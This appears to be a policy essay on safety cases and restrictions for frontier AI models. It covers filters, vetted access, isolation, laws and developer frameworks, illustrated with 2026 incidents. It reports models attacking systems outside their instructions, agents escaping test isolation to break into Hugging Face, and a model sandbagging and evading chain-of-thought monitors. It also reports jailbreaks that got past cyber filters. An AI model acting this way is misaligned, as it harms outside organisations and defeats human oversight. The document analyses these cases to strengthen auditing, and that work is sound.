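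Feakins and colleagues think much of this work starts too late. In their view, developers typically argue that a model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong with it. Aerospace engineers also run tests, such as bird strike tests on propellers, but the test is one step in an argument that begins with the design. Safety engineers first try to remove hazards, then reduce the risk from those that remain.

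The order of restrictions matters because removing material about dangerous weapons from the training data leaves the model with less dangerous knowledge for a relaxed filter to release. Feakins and colleagues accept that training data is too vast for anyone to remove the hazard completely, so developers will still need filters. Their criticism applies better to training than to what happens after release, because Buhl and colleagues discuss the earlier stages only briefly, although they already ask for a safety case that starts at the design stage and changes with the model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats as open the more basic question of whether safety cases suit a technology that changes so fast.

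### A misuse claim with its conditions marked

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed published example of a safety case that relies on safeguards. In it, a hypothetical developer pays a red team to try to get past the safeguards and records how long the team needs to get harmful requests answered. The developer then estimates how much that delay would reduce successful misuse by novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

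In this model, filters leave the underlying knowledge in place but make it slower to reach. If getting past the safeguards adds *E* days to the work that a novice could do in *t* days with an unfiltered model, then

*p*(filtered, after *t* + *E* days) = *p*(unfiltered, after *t* days),

where *p* is the chance that the attempt succeeds. To take invented numbers, suppose a novice has a 10% chance of success after 30 days with the unfiltered model, and that evading the filters takes another 60. With the filters on, the novice reaches 10% only after 90 days, by which time many people would have given up. The yearly risk is

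*R* = *a* × *D* × (average chance of success),

where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, and the average allows for how long different people persist. The developer subtracts the risk that would exist without its model to get the amount the model adds.

To calculate *r*₀, the risk with safeguards, the developer first has to calculate *r*₁, the risk without them, so it could easily report both.

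The case then makes two linked claims. The first is that risk stays below a threshold "if safeguards are kept in place" and the developer follows its own policies. A long chain of tests and expert judgements supports this claim. The second is that the safeguards will stay in place or improve. It rests on the developer's commitments and on the observation that nobody else seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. The developer could still remove them, and its future decisions get far less scrutiny than its filters, although it does commit to restricting access if the estimated risk approaches the threshold.

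An invented case shows what an auditor might look for. A developer offers a model that is good at finding weaknesses in computer networks. Ordinary customers get it with filters, and vetted security companies get a version that refuses less. The developer writes:

> Filters and vetted access keep the risk of serious cyberattacks low.

With the conditions spelled out, this becomes:

> The model adds no more than the permitted amount to the risk of serious cyberattacks, as long as
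>
> 1. the filters stay on and work about as well as they did in the tests;
> 2. only vetted companies can use the version that refuses less;
> 3. those companies follow the usage rules;
> 4. nobody outside the developer obtains the weights;
> 5. customers cannot fine-tune the model;
> 6. the model has no internet access while it works on security tasks.

| Condition | Who can lift it | How it can fail without anyone lifting it |
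|---|---|---|
| 1. Filters | The developer | Somebody finds a jailbreak |
| 2. Vetted access | The developer | A criminal steals an account or passes the vetting |
| 3. Usage rules | The developer | An employee of a vetted company ignores them |
| 4. Weights kept private | The developer | A thief copies them |
| 5. No fine-tuning | The developer | A thief fine-tunes a stolen copy |
| 6. No internet access | The developer, or a customer that runs the model's tools | Somebody gets a setting wrong, or the model finds a way out |

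The developer appears in every row, so an auditor with licensing powers could turn all six restrictions into licence conditions. The third would be weaker than the others because it relies on people behaving well, just as the Skull Valley applicant relied on pilots. An auditor could ask for a further safeguard, such as monitoring of how vetted companies use the model.

The fourth condition needs the closest attention because a thief with the weights can run the model without the developer's filters, accounts or rules. One theft therefore defeats nearly all the other conditions. Publication has the same effect and is irreversible. The delay *d* between lifting the restriction and reaching a safe state, which was a few months for the hypothetical nuclear plant, is then unlimited.

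Other failures may leave more time. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, one that works on any request. With their example figures, risk took three months to pass the threshold, because a novice's project takes a long time. The developer in their example promises to respond within one month, which would be soon enough. The same calculation would apply if the developer switched off the filters itself, except that it would know the date in advance. Clymer and colleagues warn that a month would be too slow for harm that someone could cause in days, and leave such threats to future work.

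### How sure an auditor can be that every condition holds

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies an existing method called Assurance 2.0 to part of the cyber template. In that part, the developer claims it can detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days, with one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to withdraw the model.

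The method gives each supporting claim a probability and combines them upwards. If every claim is necessary and they are independent, the probabilities multiply. A more cautious rule adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from one. Barrett and colleagues counted seven components, so for 95% confidence overall each would need a probability *p* such that

*p*⁷ = 0.95, or *p* ≈ 0.993.

The cautious rule gives almost the same answer. With less favourable example figures, including 60% for detecting an attack within a day, multiplication gives an overall confidence of about 20% and the cautious rule gives zero.

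One of the seven components concerns whether the developer would take its model offline within a day, despite the cost. Very few claims about an organisation's future conduct deserve 99.3% confidence. Barrett and colleagues tried to quantify doubts of this kind by asking 50 simulated experts, all copies of a small OpenAI model playing different roles. The panel gave a 67% probability to the objection that developers have an incentive not to shut a model down. Repeated runs gave similar answers, so the method is consistent, but the figure could still be wrong.

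If each of the six conditions in the invented claim is 99% likely to hold, multiplying gives about a 94% chance that all of them hold. At 95% each, the chance is about 74%. Multiplying treats the conditions as independent, but one company controls them all, and a decision to compete harder might lead it to relax the filters, the vetting and the ban on fine-tuning in the same month. The result therefore probably understates the chance that all six hold. It also doesn't show the chance that several fail together, which would do more harm than a single failure.

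Barrett and colleagues also suggest a new category, "contextual doubt", for outside conditions that affect safety but that the developer cannot control. A nuclear operator's drilling ban would fit this category. In the AI example, it covers thieves and careless customers but not the developer's own decision to lift a restriction. That decision needs a separate entry in the assessment.

### Tests with the safeguards off

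Evidence on what recent models can do without safeguards comes from developers and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. Anthropic said in its June 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos 5 that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Anthropic therefore cannot argue in its safety case that the model is unable to give such attackers significant help.

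That December, AISI published a capability test, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI's models had to take control of part of a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 and took about 15 hours.

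AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards and states that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on, as they are in public deployment. The network also had no human defenders, and a set-up error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes a National Cyber Security Centre official as saying that nobody should read the results as proof that AI can reliably compromise any well-protected organisation. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

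Even with these limits, the results make it hard to argue that either Astra model is unable to carry out a serious cyberattack. Sol's failures would support the argument that it is unable to do this one task, though AISI noted that better tools, a bigger budget or human guidance could all improve results. An inability argument for one model also cannot be reused for its successor.

Separately, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) tested what the model does unasked. AISI gave a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra simulated security exercises, with its cyber classifiers (filters that block hacking) switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed an unrequested attack on software outside the exercise in 29.2% of runs. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6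 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5. Astra still occasionally attacked out-of-scope systems after AISI rewrote the instructions to specify exactly which systems were in scope.

No human directed these attacks, so they bear more on whether the model can be trusted than on misuse. The 29.2% figure also applies only to exercises that AISI had modelled on earlier incidents. To convert it into a yearly risk, an auditor would need to know how often customers give the model such tasks, how often an attack would succeed against a real target and how much damage it would do. AISI said the main limitation was that the model may have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently as a result.

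OpenAI's own evidence seems to conflict with this. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model stays within its authorised scope better than Sol does. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged it for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. The conflicting findings may both be correct, because the tasks were different and a model could behave better in ordinary office work and worse in a hacking exercise. OpenAI also acknowledges that a model's awareness of being tested limits what its results can show. An auditor should therefore accept a claim of trustworthiness only for the kinds of work that the tests covered, and security work would need separate evidence.

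None of these tests measures how much of the risk the safeguards remove. AISI has studied that separately by trying to defeat the safeguards. According to an AISI report covered in Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, every system AISI had tested was vulnerable to some kind of bypass, but the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak had grown from minutes to several hours over successive models.

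That is real progress, but several hours is a small delay in Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues' model, where a serious attempt takes more than two weeks. Novices would presumably need longer than AISI's experts, unless somebody published the jailbreak. If a filter delays an attacker by only a day, account bans and rapid repairs have to provide most of the protection. An auditor can treat whatever still gets through as leakage and use the formula given earlier.

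### When the test isolation failed

Testers who switch off a model's safeguards depend on another restriction, the model's isolation from real systems. That isolation failed in July 2026 during one of OpenAI's internal security tests. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that autonomous AI agents had broken into its systems, and OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had escaped from the test.

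Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during security tests, after a configuration error left a test environment connected to the internet. AISI has also reported that when it ran one security challenge 122 times with several models, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations online in 10 of the runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

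Nobody had decided to lift the restriction in any of these cases. At OpenAI, the agents got past it. In Anthropic's case, the plan called for isolation, but the settings did not enforce it, so a reviewer who checked only the policy would have found nothing wrong. For the invented claim's condition on internet access, an auditor should therefore ask for a recent test from inside the environment, run by people who did not set it up, and an alarm that does not depend on the same settings.

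OpenAI has since tightened its rules for work on Astra and other cyber models. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists the measures: isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, stronger protection of the weights, and broader monitoring. It also reports that, according to OpenAI, Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face incident.

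More restrictions should help, but a more capable model may be better at getting around them. AISI warns that isolation and monitoring could become less reliable for this reason. A developer that upgrades its model therefore needs to test the restrictions again, even if it has not changed any of them.

AISI simulated everything in its September study, so the model could not harm anyone, but it may have detected the simulation. A test on live systems would remove that doubt, but it would put real organisations at risk if the isolation failed again.

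## What happens when an AI developer relaxes a restriction

Nobody meant to end the isolation in those tests, but a developer can also relax or end a restriction on purpose, by widening access to a model, making its filters less sensitive, letting customers fine-tune it or publishing its weights. Buhl and colleagues count the release of a system to certain users as deployment and note that deployment comes in many degrees. On that definition, a developer that expands access from fifty approved users to five thousand has deployed the model again, even though the model hasn't changed.

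The developer earns more from a model that more people can use and that refuses fewer requests, so it gains from lifting the restriction, unlike the nuclear operator in the drilling example. It can make the change within a day, though the law or its own policy may require it to finish a review first.

A developer cannot recall model weights once it has published them. Before publishing, it has to assess the model with every filter removed and other people's fine-tuning added, so the strictest of the three views is the only workable one for this decision.

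### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with large-scale cyberattacks. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how they can comply. Under its Safety and Security chapter, a developer that has signed the code sends the EU's AI Office a report on each such model. In the report, the developer must justify its view that the risk is acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail.

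The developer must update the report if it has reason to think something has materially undermined the justification. The chapter's examples include further training, access to new tools and a change in how people use the model. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new risk assessment before the change reaches the market. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has also committed to reassess at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. The developer does not need the AI Office's approval for an update, but the Office can evaluate a model itself. Since August 2026, the European Commission can also fine the developer.

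California's SB 53 has been in effect since 1 January 2026, according to TensorFeed. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a modification is substantial, so the developer largely determines which modified models need a report. Giving more customers access to an unmodified model may well not require one. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but doesn't need anyone's approval for the change.

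OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets the Californian and European rules. It covers released models and, in some cases, models used internally, where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight. TensorFeed notes that OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework goes beyond what the law requires. OpenAI could presumably weaken that framework's extra promises without breaking either law.

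Enforcement tends to come after an incident. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, four months after the break-in at Hugging Face. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as saying the break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's approach and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. If developers relax restrictions at random times of year, auditors will review each change about six months later on average. California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have the attorney general license private bodies to certify developers. Certification would give a developer a defence in lawsuits over harm its model caused. A certifier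 could require advance notice of any loosening as a condition of certification, but if several certifiers competed, developers might choose the most lenient.

| Law and status | What triggers a reassessment | Who reviews | Approval first? | Closest view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (in force; signing the code is voluntary) | Anything that materially undermines the justification | The developer; the AI Office can examine the model | No, but the developer must finish its assessment before a deliberate change | A restriction counts if the approval is bound to it |
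| California SB 53 (in force) | A new or substantially modified model; a yearly review of the framework | The developer; the attorney general enforces | No | The same, though the developer writes the terms |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much as in California | The developer; the state oversees | No | The same as California |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | The annual audit | An auditor | An audit is not an approval | Limited and proven credit |
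| California SB 813 (2025 bill) | Whatever the certifier's rules specify | A private certifier | Only for developers that want the certificate | Between the two |

### What developers promise

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025, calls for a new assessment when a significant change in how people can use a model makes the old one inapplicable. Its examples of significant changes include fine-tuning and the release of weights. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. This is closest to tying the approval to the restriction, but the company is both applicant and auditor, and no outsider has to agree.

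The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first publicly acknowledge the change and conclude that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. An auditor should list a competitor's release among the events that could end a restriction, because the restriction can depend on what other companies do. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

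OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, goes further for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It calls for structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases as a "north star" but acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

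A Chinese news report by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure. Someone from another team looks for weaknesses in the safety case and writes a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, OpenAI must have a plan to pause every affected run immediately. Auditors are to get enough access to check whether the case is valid.

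These rules put the burden of proof on the team that wants to proceed, which is similar to the view that a restriction should get only limited credit, and only when that credit is proven. But they apply only to reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they do not cover internal or external deployment, the stages where a developer widens access.

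OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) also covers deployment. It requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. OpenAI says it has held back a successor model, GPT-6.1 Astra, for safety reasons. The post says the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, which is a weaker commitment than the training rules make. The reviews it describes happen when a model moves to a new stage, which a public model does not do when its developer relaxes a filter.

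Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Version 3 relies on published Risk Reports and a safety roadmap, and Anthropic decides what follows from them. The earlier policy promised to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic told Axios that its commitment to safe scaling has not changed. But a safety case that cited the old promise would have needed a review that month, because a company can withdraw its own promise to keep a restriction. The reports bring Anthropic's policy closer to limited and proven credit, though the promise has become less binding.

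The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a review of the safety case before Google launches a model that has reached one of the framework's critical capability levels. A governance body inside the company decides whether the case is adequate, and the company may update the case after launch. Like OpenAI's framework, it makes approval depend on safeguards and leaves the decision to the company.

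### GPT-6 Astra's staged access

OpenAI began restricting work on Astra in August 2026, when it could not rule out that the model had reached the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) links the need for stronger monitoring and containment to this finding and to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI planned to ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model before release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

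On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level. Two days later it released Astra, with filters on the public version. At first only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced security work, and OpenAI said it would later extend this access through Daybreak Blue. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* describes Daybreak as a two-tier programme for security partners. Blue offers general models for defensive work, and Red offers models that are trained to find and exploit weaknesses and that refuse fewer requests.

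OpenAI made clear that the launch restrictions were temporary. In *Path to Astra* (2026), the company expects them to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" and promises to reduce interruptions and expand access. A safety case written for the launch would therefore hold only until OpenAI began relaxing the restrictions.

The evidence in the post is mostly OpenAI's own. In its tests of attempts to jailbreak the model for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%, so about a fifth as many requests got through. OpenAI also built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in, with surrounding systems as bait. Without production safeguards, Sol went after the bait in 56% of tests and Astra never did. But in AISI's simulated exercises, Astra attacked targets outside its instructions.

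OpenAI tested Astra on 20 recent, serious flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. Astra exploited them far more often than Sol had, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI ran these tests on Astra with Daybreak Blue access, the version it meant to give to more people. The results are good evidence of how dangerous that version is, but the post has much less evidence on how well the vetting works.

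OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at launch, gives evidence against relying heavily on monitors. OpenAI reads the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers) for signs of misbehaviour. Astra controls that text better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating details. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests and sometimes complete sabotage tasks without being detected. OpenAI says this happened mainly when testers pushed the model to do it. Even so, if OpenAI cites its monitoring to justify looser filters, it needs to show that the monitoring still works on this model.

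Starting with a small group provides less evidence than one might expect. Suppose that 50 companies use the less restricted version for three months and none of them misuses it or loses an account to a thief. That is 12.5 company-years without an incident. By a standard rule of thumb, 95% confidence only rules out rates above

3 ÷ 12.5 = 0.24 incidents per company a year.

The true rate might be one incident a year per 1,000 companies. The group of 50 would then have an incident about once in 20 years, and 5,000 companies would have about five a year. A trial without incidents cannot distinguish that rate from one a hundred times higher. A developer therefore needs other evidence before it widens access, such as whether outsiders who try to pass the vetting under false names or use a stolen account succeed.

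### The suspension and return of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with filters against cyberattacks, and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners for defensive work. Any claim that Fable 5 was safe for general use therefore depended on the filters.

Amazon researchers then found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On Friday 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, including those inside the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The government's letter to Anthropic gave no details of the security concern, according to the company's statement in Willison (2026), *Statement on the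 US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

Anthropic quickly suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time and so could not carry out the narrower measure the government had asked for. An auditor could ask developers to rehearse partial stops, such as cutting off one country or one kind of task, as well as complete ones.

The government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls four days later. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after about 18 days. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a fragile truce.

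Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models the company tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. This is strong evidence that the reported bypass gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. It shows less about what a better technique might extract from a model that finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled people.

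Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The figure needs some care because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Attempts are probably not independent, and a hundred blocked requests ought to draw attention to the account. Anthropic adds that in the few remaining cases the answer may lack the detail an attacker needs.

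The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That is more outside checking than most relaxations get, although the verdict was reported by the company whose product was under review. If even the old filters were strong, it is unclear why the government kept the model offline for so long.

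The restriction was tighter after the episode than before it. Anthropic's classifiers deliberately block some harmless requests as a safety margin, so that a small bypass reaches only material that is probably harmless. Fable 5 launched with a larger margin than any earlier model, and the new classifier interrupts ordinary programming more often, so Anthropic plans to reduce these false alarms. Each reduction narrows the margin, so a bypass that was trivial in June might reach something harmful in December.

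Anthropic has promised to give the government early access to major new models and their safeguards, notify it promptly of serious jailbreaks, and let it test the safeguards Anthropic builds in response. Anthropic does not explicitly promise to consult anyone before making an existing filter less sensitive.

Anthropic and several other companies are also drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many tasks it works for, how little effort an attack takes and how easily someone could find the technique. A regulator could require a reassessment when a jailbreak reaches a certain score, but it would have to set that threshold low, because the most severe class can include attacks already under way. Anthropic commits to start work immediately on that class, and its example is a jailbreak that somebody is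 already using against power grids or banks.

The government's order came closest to the view that a safety case should count a restriction only as far as evidence shows it works. After someone got past Fable 5's filters, officials wanted evidence of better ones before the public could use the model again. They did not demand that the model be safe without filters, which would have kept it off the market.

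### Safety cases that update with monitoring

Filters, jailbreaks and user numbers change from week to week, far faster than the surroundings of a nuclear plant. In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Cârlan and colleagues propose software that links each claim in a safety case to its evidence and partly automates revisions. They borrow two methods from self-driving cars. The first, checkable arguments, lets the software detect when a claim no longer matches the system, much as Kelly and McDermid wanted. The second, safety performance indicators, uses measurements with thresholds to show whether a claim still holds while the system is in use.

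For the hypothetical model that finds weaknesses in networks, one indicator might be the weekly share of harmful test requests that get past the filters. If the safety case assumes 2% and the figure reaches 5%, the software marks the claim about the filters as failed, along with every claim that depends on it. Someone then has to decide whether to tighten the filters or restrict access. The developer could also use the indicator before relaxing a filter, by running the looser version against the same tests to see which claims fail.

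The system can only track what somebody has thought to measure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model that works on tasks for long periods failed during limited internal use in ways that none of the tests before deployment had captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole tasks and then restored limited access. The failures appeared because people were using the model, which is a fair reason to give it to a few users first. Cârlan and colleagues themselves say that the first version of the safety argument matters most, particularly where the harm could be severe.

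An indicator can also look good because the monitor has stopped working. If a model learns to keep evidence of misbehaviour out of its written reasoning, the monitor raises fewer alarms. Developers should therefore test their monitors, for instance by planting known misbehaviour and measuring how much the monitors catch.

### Evaluators inside the company

When a developer is both applicant and auditor, someone else has to check its evidence, and a visitor who sees only the finished model cannot check much of it. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with four organisations:

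- Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against OpenAI and whether its safeguards would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) puts its team at six people for four months.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
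- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The terms give the evaluators some independence. The blogger thezvi quotes Apollo's account of them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

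Critics say this falls well short of the pledge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may talk to and approves in advance what Transluce may see. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment is narrower than METR had proposed. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, recalled that in the week he left, outside auditors were bargaining over small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised them far more.

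Access for a few days would not be enough either. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR employees and another researcher spent six days on site in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had much worse judgement than human researchers.

For an auditor interested in restrictions, the scope of the assessments matters more than the disputes over access. OpenAI says the first assessments focus on training and internal use. thezvi objects that none of them checks whether the company follows its own safety practices. The announced plans also don't include an evaluator's review of any decision to widen access to a released model. Transluce hopes to do something closer to this in a further assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would look at how test results inform release decisions. An embedded evaluator could review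 decisions to widen access well, because it would learn of a planned relaxation weeks before the public and could ask to see the revised safety case.

### Whether prior approval would slow useful releases

None of the laws or company policies described here requires a developer to get outside approval before relaxing a safeguard. Developers can reasonably object to such a requirement because security companies use these models to find flaws before criminals do, and the flaws stay open during each week of review. OpenAI admits that Astra's checks sometimes block legitimate defensive work. If Anthropic is right about the weaker models, the suspension of Fable 5 kept a useful tool from the public for 18 days and denied attackers very little.

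A developer that waits alone may also lose customers to one that doesn't. OpenAI has proposed shared limits, under which every developer would have to show that its safeguards are adequate before exceeding an agreed level of capability. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves open both the level and what would count as adequate. The limits also apply to building stronger models, so a developer could meet them and still loosen the filters on an existing model.

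The burden of approval depends on how many changes need it. The NRC staff's terms for Yucca Mountain sorted changes into grades, and a similar scheme could work for AI restrictions. A developer could tighten a filter without asking. It would give notice of a small loosening, and the auditor would have a few days to object. Opening the least restricted version to thousands of new companies would need advance approval, and the auditor would have a deadline to answer. Publishing the model's weights would need the fullest review.

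This would still delay some useful work, and an auditor without enough skilled staff would delay more. Deadlines would have to be much shorter than the NRC's 60 days, because developers release new models every few months. But developers already face delay without an agreed procedure. The US government took Fable 5 away three days after its launch, with no common standard for how serious a bypass has to be, and Anthropic concluded that government involvement in releases needs "a durable, transparent process".
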